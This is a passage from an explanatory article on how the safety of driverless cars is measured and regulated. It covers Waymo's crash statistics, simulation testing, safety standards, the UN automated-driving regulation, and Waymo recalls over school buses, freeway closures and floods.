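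Only Waymo's record allows even a rough calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and that Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless miles. In China, Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

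The result for Waymo depends on which crashes count:

| Fatal crashes counted, through June 2026 | Number | Rate per 100 million miles | Upper limit at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that involved a Waymo car | 2 | 0.74 | 2.3 |
| Only those a Waymo car caused | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The first row isn't directly comparable to the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, though it looks better. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of every vehicle on the road, while a company's record counts every fatal crash its cars are in. If seven companies each owned one car in a seven-car pileup that killed one person, each would have a fatal crash on its record. Police-reported crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles. Depending on how closely fatal crashes match that average, a human-driven fleet would have been in roughly three to five fatal crashes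 over the same distance. The chance of two or fewer is 42 percent if the expected number is three, and 12 percent if it is five. Neither probability is low enough to show that Waymo's cars are safer.

The same mismatch affects an argument against Waymo. Zipper reported in January 2026 that Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, had divided Waymo's first 127 million miles by two fatal crashes. The result, one every 64 million miles, was worse than the figure of about 80 million for Americans in general. By June 2026 the same calculation gave one every 136 million miles, which is better than average. One more fatal crash would have made it one every 90 million, slightly worse than the national figure of 91 million for 2025, so the calculation can't settle whether Waymo's rate is better than average.

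Counting only the fatal crashes that a Waymo car caused allows a better comparison with the national rate, because it assigns most deaths to one driver. Waymo caused none in 271.3 million miles, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the US average for 2025. But this method requires a judgment about who caused each crash. Drivers also don't cause every road death, so the fair comparison is somewhat below 1.10, and the rate on city streets may be lower still. If the right figure were half the national rate, Waymo would need about 545 million miles without causing a fatal crash to bring its upper limit down to that figure.

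So the record makes a death rate several times the human rate unlikely, but it can't yet show that the rate is lower. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, which is why it groups them with serious injuries.

Liu also told Zipper that outsiders lack the raw data to judge robotaxi safety. Kelsey Piper replies, in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, that companies must report every serious incident and that anyone can download the records. Piper is right about the crashes, but Liu also wants designed experiments that control for weather and road conditions, and that request is harder to meet with road data.

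### Making rare events common in simulation

Engineers can run such experiments in a simulator, which can also produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. The main technique is importance sampling, in which engineers deliberately overrepresent these situations, then give each resulting crash less weight to compensate.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the software under test crashes in one of every ten such cut-ins but never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in a million encounters. If a simulator copied real traffic, engineers would need about 96 million encounters to see about 96 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within 20 percent.

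Now suppose that half of all simulated encounters contain the cut-in. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 contain it and about 100 end in a crash. The cut-in is 50,000 times as common as on the road, so each crash gets a weight of 1/50,000. The estimate is

100 × (1/50,000) / 2,000 = 1 in a million.

This is the right answer, with about the same precision, from 2,000 runs instead of 96 million. In general, if a situation *x* has probability *f*(*x*) on the road and *g*(*x*) in the simulator, a crash in that situation gets the weight *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).

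Real traffic is harder because a crash can depend on a long sequence of moves by several vehicles. If the simulator makes every move more dangerous, the weights multiply along the sequence and vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. The simulator has to leave most moves natural and change only the few that strongly affect whether a crash happens.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) describes a neural network trained to choose those moments. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Here the program controlled the surrounding vehicles, and the reward favoured manoeuvres that made the crash estimate more efficient. The curse of rarity hampered ordinary training, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training record and joined the critical ones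 together.

The trained vehicles made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A test that needs 275 million ordinary miles would then need between 2,750 and 275,000. The researchers also tested a real automated car in simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks.

### Failures that the simulator leaves out

Importance sampling corrects for how often a situation appears in the simulator, but only if it appears at all. Suppose the software in the cut-in example also crashes into every overturned truck, and that it meets one in every 2 million encounters. Its true crash rate is then 1.5 in a million. If the simulator has no overturned trucks, the estimate stays at one in a million, and running more simulations narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

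The engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the engineers assumed, the real crash rate from them is double the estimate, however many runs they use.

Perception is particularly hard to test in simulation. Feng and colleagues' simulated vehicles have no bodies for a camera or lidar to detect, so the tests check the car's decisions much more than its perception. To test perception, a simulator has to generate realistic sensor data, including whatever makes a real detector fail. An engineer who doesn't know that yellow clothing causes failures has no reason to simulate more of it.

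Waymo has used simulation to get some evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have. But because the simulation includes only those crashes, it leaves out any that a human driver would have avoided and a driverless car would not.

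A car's total failure rate is the sum of the rate from situations in the simulator and the rate from everything else. Simulation can estimate the first part very precisely, but developers still have to estimate the second by counting miles on the road. Even if none of Waymo's 271.3 million miles had included a death from a cause missing from its simulator, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles from such causes, which is roughly the human death rate from all causes.

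## Which assumptions of safety engineering an open world breaks

Neither road miles nor simulation can rule out a cause of death that nobody has thought of. But carmakers also analyse a design before release, using a procedure long used for parts such as brakes and steering.

Suppose a fault could make a steering motor turn the wheels by itself. Engineers list this as a hazard. They rate how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could control it. A higher rating means stricter development. They then write a requirement to control the hazard, such as that the electronics must cut the motor's power within 20 milliseconds of a wrong command. They verify it by sending wrong commands and timing the response. Once the design meets all its requirements, they release the car.

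In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen explain that the industry presumes a car is safe once it enters series production, and attributes any safety defect found later to faulty development or manufacturing. They argue that several assumptions behind this procedure fail when a car drives itself on public roads.

### Listing the hazards

A steering motor has a limited number of parts, and engineers can ask how each might fail. But a perception system can fail even when every part works, because of something outside the car.

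Engineers can still list the dangerous things a car can do, such as failing to brake, braking for no reason, leaving its lane or stopping in a bad place, because there are only so many. The list of conditions that lead to them is open-ended. Safety engineers call these triggering conditions, and Rahmani and colleagues describe edge cases as prime examples.

Rating hazards one at a time can also miss their combined risk. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, a hazard that can kill and that drivers can hardly control gets the strictest of four levels if it arises in a common situation, but the mildest if the situation is very rare. That is reasonable for a single hazard, but Koopman and Widen point out that the standard doesn't explicitly require anyone to add up the risks. Suppose a car has 1,000 rare hazards, each causing one serious-injury crash per billion miles.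 Each looks negligible, but together they cause one such crash per million miles, almost five times the human benchmark.

### Specifying a pedestrian

Safety engineering assumes requirements that are precise enough to test, such as "cut the power within 20 milliseconds." "Detect pedestrians" doesn't meet that standard until somebody decides whether it includes a child in a cardboard costume or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van. Engineers would have little need for machine learning if they could write a complete rule. Abrecht and colleagues note that neural networks suit such problems precisely because they don't need an explicit specification.

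In practice, the labelled examples serve as the specification. If the labelling instructions don't mention a person's legs visible under a van and the labellers skip them, the network learns to ignore them. A test set labelled under the same instructions then counts the miss as correct.

Software can also make wrong assumptions about familiar kinds of objects. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. The car's software detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front half, and the car drove into the back half. The software needed to account for the bus bending as well as detect it.

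Regulators face the same difficulty. In May 2026, experts working on UN rules for automated driving considered adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the decision, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

### Covering the requirements with tests

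If the steering electronics respond correctly to one wrong command, they will usually respond correctly to similar ones. But a neural network that passes on one image may fail on another that looks much the same to people. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network mistook a monkey for a person after researchers pasted a guitar over the picture.

There are also far too many combinations of conditions to test. If testers describe a scene by ten properties, such as weather, light and road type, and each has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A well-chosen set of 50 tests can include every pair of values, but for any given four properties it can include at most 50 of the 625 combinations of values. The corner case described earlier, with ice, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road, is a combination of four values.

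Test scores can also mislead. If nearly identical frames from one drive end up in both the training and test sets, the score will be too high. Cityscapes avoids this by assigning each city to only one set. Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks with equal scores can have completely different weaknesses, and that an average score gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as one just ahead.

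### Keeping to the described environment

Conventional safety cases cover a stated use in a stated environment, and people keep the machine within those limits. For example, a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce such limits itself, and its environment changes even if the company never expands its service area. New vehicles appear and clothing fashions change, while the car's own sensors age.

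Koopman and Widen think it is harder for a car to recognise that it has exceeded its limits than to stop safely afterwards. A perception system might correctly classify yellow emergency tape as too flimsy to damage the car, but fail to detect that the tape means "keep out". Robotaxis have dragged such tape and downed power lines along a street.

### Driving without a driver

The conventional rating scores a hazard lower if a driver could control it. When there is no driver, engineers can assume that no one will control the hazard, which leads to stricter requirements. But human drivers also do useful things that no requirement mentions, and changing the rating doesn't account for those.

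Koopman and Widen give the example of a driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead and takes another route. A robotaxi that drives on may get in the way of fire engines without hitting anything. By August 2023, San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person, but delays and distractions at an emergency are themselves a risk.

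### What the standards require

Four documents now divide up this work. They differ most in how they treat hazardous scenarios that developers don't yet know about.

| Standard | Main subject | Unknown hazardous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in vehicle electronics | Mostly outside its scope |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | Developers must show that the risk from them is acceptable, then monitor it |
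| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | Developers must plan for them and use road data to find them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Weaknesses found in operation lead to new requirements |

ISO 26262 deals with failures and with behaviour that departs from the design intent. It assumes that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Uber's crash in Tempe shows that this assumption can fail, because the car's one-second delay before braking worked as designed.

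ISO 21448 covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with incomplete requirements and with technical limits, such as a sensor's range. It sorts scenarios into four areas, illustrated here with examples from earlier sections:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car detects a pedestrian in ordinary clothes | Developers know that the car misses people in yellow |
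| **Unknown** | The car mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping | The car misses people in yellow, but nobody has noticed |

Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios and make them harmless, for example by retraining the network, but the standard doesn't require them to find every one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that they set acceptance criteria for the residual risk, the risk that remains after they have dealt with the known hazards. They must then show that the unknown scenarios also meet these criteria. After release, they check whether their risk estimate was accurate.

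This is a sensible approach, but the estimate is about scenarios nobody has found, so it has the mileage problem from the previous section. Koopman and Widen object that the standard still presumes developers can make the risk acceptable before the first release. A heavy tail could make that impossible in practice.

UL 4600 allows for more uncertainty, because developers may expect the risk to be acceptable at release while admitting that they could be wrong. They must then track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case remains valid on the road. The standard also strongly recommends adding up the whole vehicle's risks, and it counts damage to property and the environment as losses. But it gives whoever writes the safety case considerable freedom to define "safe". Koopman was a main author of UL 4600, so his favourable view of it is not neutral.

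Indicators that rely on a car's own perception can also miss its detection failures. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises European Commission research based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving well, with an AuROC of 88 percent. But a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian can't measure the distance to them. An indicator for such misses has to come from another source, such as a second sensor or a person who reviews the recording.

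ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older ISO standards to machine learning. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it with only one of them, ISO 26262, to software that estimates a battery's charge, and explains that this is enough only because the system has no complex sensors. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the AI's requirements from sources including a definition of its possible inputs and any weaknesses found in operation.

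*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a more basic gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already turned the risk target for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption is wrong for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. Deriving those error rates is hard. In the earlier calculation of a permitted miss rate, plausible changes to two unmeasured numbers changed the result by a factor of 10,000.

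### Fourteen concerns about deep learning

Abrecht and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch list 14 "safety concerns" for perception networks in four groups: the open world, the data, the network itself, and its evaluation. Each concern can cause a weakness that has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In the yellow-clothing example, the concern is the gap in the training data, and the triggering condition is a road worker in yellow.

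Tracing the cause of a miss matters because the remedy depends on it. More recordings would help if the training data lacked people in yellow, but if labellers had marked those people wrongly, the labels would have to be corrected first.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that a detector may be less accurate on classes that seldom appear in the data, and that in a heavy-tailed distribution, rare cases are together too probable to ignore. Emphasising rare cases in training can make the network worse at common ones, so developers have to justify that choice and test for side effects.

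The paper also proposes counting the limits of testing toward the residual risk, because tests can't reveal every unwanted property of a network. Developers have to argue that what they don't know adds little enough to that risk. The paper doesn't give a way to calculate the amount, and it deliberately focuses on problems rather than remedies. Its list is most useful for checking whether a safety case has left something out.

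Abrecht and colleagues add that unknown influences leave a residual risk in any automated driving system, with or without neural networks. Replacing the network with hand-written rules would therefore not eliminate that risk.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Governments are now building rules around the safety case. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in two votes under two treaties (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

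UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU countries and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has matching technical requirements but belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the regulation as a non-binding template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

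Regulation 185 is not yet in force, but officials expect it to take effect in January 2027. The United Nations notified the treaty's members on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will be blocked only if more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of 62.

The rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case, run an externally audited safety management system, and report on their cars' performance after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a requirement from the draft that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical performance targets.

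Unlike a fixed list of tests, a broad duty also applies to situations that regulators didn't foresee, but it is much harder to check. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts specific rules, such as a minimum following distance, with general ones. A car can pass or fail a test of following distance, but general rules have no strict measures, so the manufacturer has to make a convincing argument. British officials have also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them.

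The UN approach to unknown hazardous scenarios resembles that of ISO 21448. Regulators check whether the manufacturer's analysis covers "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, and monitoring after release has to catch the rest. The cars must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver. But draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers explain how they apply that standard, with no preferred method, so two companies could meet it in quite different ways.

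The experts are already working on amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. Japan has asked how to regulate end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to trace after an accident. Britain has asked what a car should do when remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to some Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout.

The UN text will probably have little immediate effect in the United States. The law firm Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy it into US rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and driving through work zones.

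### Safety as a set of constraints

Companies often say a driverless car is safe enough if it causes less harm on average than human drivers. Koopman and Widen want to replace this comparison with a set of constraints, and they define a system as acceptably safe only if a safety case shows that it meets all of them. Lower average harm can be one constraint. Others might limit a single risk, forbid a pattern of harm, or require the car to obey traffic law.

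They also widen the definition of loss to include harm to society, such as a stalled car blocking an ambulance. They remove the phrase that limits a safety case to a given environment, so developers also have to answer for what the car does outside that environment.

In one of their hypothetical cases, human drivers kill 100 people, 20 of them pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 50 people, 40 of them pedestrians. Total deaths fall by half, but pedestrian deaths double. A company that looked only at the total would call this a success, while a limit on pedestrian deaths would rule it out.

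Keeping the cars off the road until they meet that limit would mean 50 more deaths in total for as long as the delay lasted. The case for the constraint is that pedestrians get few of the benefits and never agreed to the extra risk, and that it gives developers a reason to fix the pattern. Koopman and Widen's definitions include no method for weighing these considerations or for resolving conflicts between constraints. For example, a car that has just hit someone may need to stay still but also to clear the way for an ambulance.

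The proposal has a precedent in US regulation. NHTSA already treats a pattern of dangerous behaviour as a defect and has not traditionally asked whether the vehicle is safer overall, so a car with a better average record can still face a recall. The proposed definitions would make developers consider such patterns before release.

### The case for release without a full list

Human drivers get their licences after a short test on a few streets. Examiners rely on general competence and don't list the hazards drivers will meet. A robotaxi company can go further by choosing easy streets, recording every mile, and correcting the whole fleet after one bad event.

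Delay also leads to more deaths and injuries if the cars are already safer than human drivers. At four million miles a week, a fleet covers 208 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 44 serious-injury crashes over that distance at the benchmark rate. If the driverless cars had half as many and replaced human driving mile for mile, each year of waiting would mean about 22 more serious-injury crashes.

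This is a strong argument against requiring a complete list of hazards, and none of the four standards requires one. It is a much weaker argument for leaving a known hazard in place, because a company can often fix the hazard without withdrawing the service. The argument also depends on the domain staying narrow. Monitoring finds some hazards only after they have caused harm, which is easier to accept when the harm is a scraped bumper than when it is a death.

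### When the excluded conditions arrive anyway

Narrowing the operational design domain works best for conditions that stay in one place. A company that avoids freeways doesn't need to list the hazards of freeways. Other conditions arrive on streets that were suitable an hour earlier:

| Condition | What the company can do in advance | What the car still has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway traffic | Leave freeways off the map | Almost nothing |
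| Road works | Add reported closures to the map | Works that are unreported or have moved |
| Flooding | Suspend service before a storm | Sudden or local floods |
| Power cuts | Very little, unless the cut is planned | Dark signals and lost communications |

For flooding, the rate at which cars drive into water is

*r* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*),

where *r* is how often a car would meet a flooded lane, *a* is the share the company avoids by planning, and *d* is the share of the rest that the car recognises and handles safely. Suppose a car would meet one every 100,000 miles, suspensions avoid 90 percent, and the car handles 95 percent of the others. It then enters a flooded lane once every 20 million miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week would do so about every five weeks, compared with twice a week without the suspensions.

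Narrowing the domain helps a great deal, but safety still depends on perception. The domain restriction and the perception system may also fail together. If a water main bursts on a dry day, the weather forecast won't include the flood, and a network that has learned to associate floods with rain may be slow to recognise the water.

In 2023, a robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Excluding wet concrete from the car's operating domain would not have helped unless the car could recognise it or the barriers around it. Recognising the condition isn't always enough either. Waymo issued a recall over cars that slowed for flooded lanes without stopping.

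Power cuts are the hardest case, because a car can't leave the affected area without first driving through it. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding in 2023 that the robotaxi company blamed on a nearby concert overloading the mobile network. They asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or power to traffic signals. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 partly answered their question, as Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals in one day. If their domain had excluded dark signals, the cars would have had to stop at the first one they reached. Making the cars more capable was safer in that situation than narrowing the domain.

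Restarting after a stop is also a problem. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes an EU rule that lets a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after the car's own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. A car can check that a failed sensor works again, but to check that floodwater has drained away, it needs the same perception that may have failed to recognise the flood. The decision may therefore fall to a remote operator looking at the same camera images.

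Some rules work without identifying the condition. Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another robotaxi has just got stuck. The rule doesn't help the first car, but it protects the rest of the fleet whether the cause is a flood, wet concrete or something nobody has listed.

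## What the record of driverless fleets shows

A fleet with hundreds of millions of driverless miles offers a direct test of whether edge cases dominate safety. Waymo's is the best documented. Its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they repeatedly have problems in the same few kinds of situation, which has led to recalls, federal investigations and a ban from California's freeways.

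### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. That means about three serious crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human benchmark rate, and about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020.

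The human figures are the benchmarks introduced earlier, with one adjustment. Crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

The weakest step is the correction for unreported injury crashes, because it applies a national estimate to every city. Without the correction, the benchmark drops from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 percent lower.

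Koopman's point about empty cars also explains only part of the gap. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are down by 82 percent too. The comparison covers only surface streets, which is a more important limit here because some of Waymo's most persistent failures have happened on freeways.

### The IIHS study

In July 2026 IIHS, the insurers' research body, published an independent check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started from 1,692 federal reports that all driverless operators filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Dropping those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two that had missing descriptions, left 736.

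The researchers then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. This method replaces the modelled correction for under-reporting with a judgement about each crash. The judgement is subjective, and nearly all the descriptions have redactions, but counting every "maybe" against Waymo makes the estimate cautious.

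Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles by then. Their crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent, and their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The overall results by city varied widely:

| Area | Driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
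| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure, which IIHS gives as 4 percent in its press release, is almost uninformative because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate.

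The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used a human rate for the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in the denser city. Their rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from its weighting toward busy districts.

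Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco through June 2026 was 90 percent below its own benchmark, but would be only about 47 percent below the IIHS benchmark. The IIHS comparison is harsh on Waymo because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. I trust the direction of these results much more than their exact size.

### Who hits whom

Sorting Waymo's injury crashes by type shows where the reduction comes from:

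| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

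Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the remaining crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but the IIHS study recorded which vehicle struck the other. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. They were rear-ended 13 times, a rate 40 percent below that of human drivers, though with so few crashes this second difference could be due to chance.

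The Waymo car was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes and was standing still in 28. Teoh and colleagues judged it the main contributor in five crashes and possibly in another five. Most of the crashes therefore resulted from ordinary mistakes by other people, and better handling of rare scenes would have prevented few of them.

A perception error can still lead to a rear-end collision if a car brakes for something that isn't there and is hit from behind. Among 53 front-to-rear crashes involving any company's automated cars, the automated car was the striking vehicle in three but the likely or possible main contributor in seven. So in at least four, it probably contributed to the crash without being the striking vehicle. The study doesn't report how many of these involved needless braking.

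The ten crashes to which a Waymo car may have been the main contributor amount to one every five million miles. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a car has one safety-relevant encounter per mile and that one miss in ten leads to a reportable crash. Even if misses caused all ten crashes, the car would have missed only once in 500,000 encounters. If only one miss in 1,000 led to a crash, it would have missed once in 5,000 encounters, which is 99.98 percent reliability. Either way, the complete car, with its several sensors and backups, does far better than 99 percent.

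### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a defect it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software already had a feature to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move. The change to prediction had created a fault in a situation the cars previously handled.

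Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its recall filing of 10 December lists 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

At least one incident seems to have had a different cause. In Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus and passed close to children who were getting off, according to the document opening NHTSA's investigation. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking the car's path and that the sensors could not detect the bus's lights or stop sign, EVMagz reports. NHTSA reasoned that earlier incidents of this kind were likely because the fleet was driving two million miles a week.

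Waymo said the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after the company had announced software changes, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, but Waymo refused.

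In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," a district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Education Week (2026) put the Austin total at 23 violations by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation. One of the January cases was the one described earlier, in which the remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

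Pickford, speaking for the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". That may be unfair to the December test. Waymo told The Independent that the two sides had collected data on various light patterns and conditions and that it was reviewing the results. Nobody has published whether or when software trained on those data reached the cars, so the next violations may have involved a version that had never used them. The test also covered only seven buses in a parking lot, a small sample of the conditions on a street, where traffic can block the view and the sun can be behind the warning lights.

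Pickford also argued that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket. But by June 2026 Waymo's Austin cars had together covered as many miles as about 1,500 average motorists do in a year, so a rate per mile would be a fairer comparison than treating the fleet as one driver. In its recall filing, Waymo mentions reviewing how often people illegally pass school buses, but it gives no figures.

NHTSA is still reviewing whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, through a recall query it began in November 2026 that covers 2,895 cars. Most of the school-bus incidents it identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, and that the public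 version of NHTSA's document hides the total number of incidents. Eight months without a citation is a good sign, although schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

### Closed freeways

Waymo's failures at freeway closures came in clusters. The company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

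On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and entered an active work zone. According to the filing, the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority among competing hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also improved its information on planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

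Closed-lane incidents continued despite the earlier fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

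Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall, covering 4,488 cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

These numbers can't show whether the June remedy helped. There were 13 incidents in about five weeks of spring and 11 in about six weeks of autumn, but Waymo had restricted its freeway driving for part of the spring, and the filings don't give freeway mileage for either period. The number of incidents per freeway mile would have fallen by more than 80 percent if the cars drove five times as far in the autumn, but risen if they drove half as far.

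At least 15 of the 24 incidents happened on just three days, when several cars with the same software met the same or similar closures. This is the common-cause failure described earlier, so the 24 incidents represent far fewer than 24 independent tests.

### Floods and hand signals

The flood recall, which covered 3,791 cars, followed a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. That day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

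When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. The restrictions make the cars less likely to encounter a flood but no better at handling one. Water still reaches streets where they are driving, as it did in November when a storm stranded several Waymo cars in San Francisco.

Another recall, filed in November alongside the one for closed freeways, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally assume that an officer who is briefly out of sight still wants traffic to wait. Waymo had finished installing an update by 6 November, two weeks before it filed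 the recall.

### What crash counts leave out

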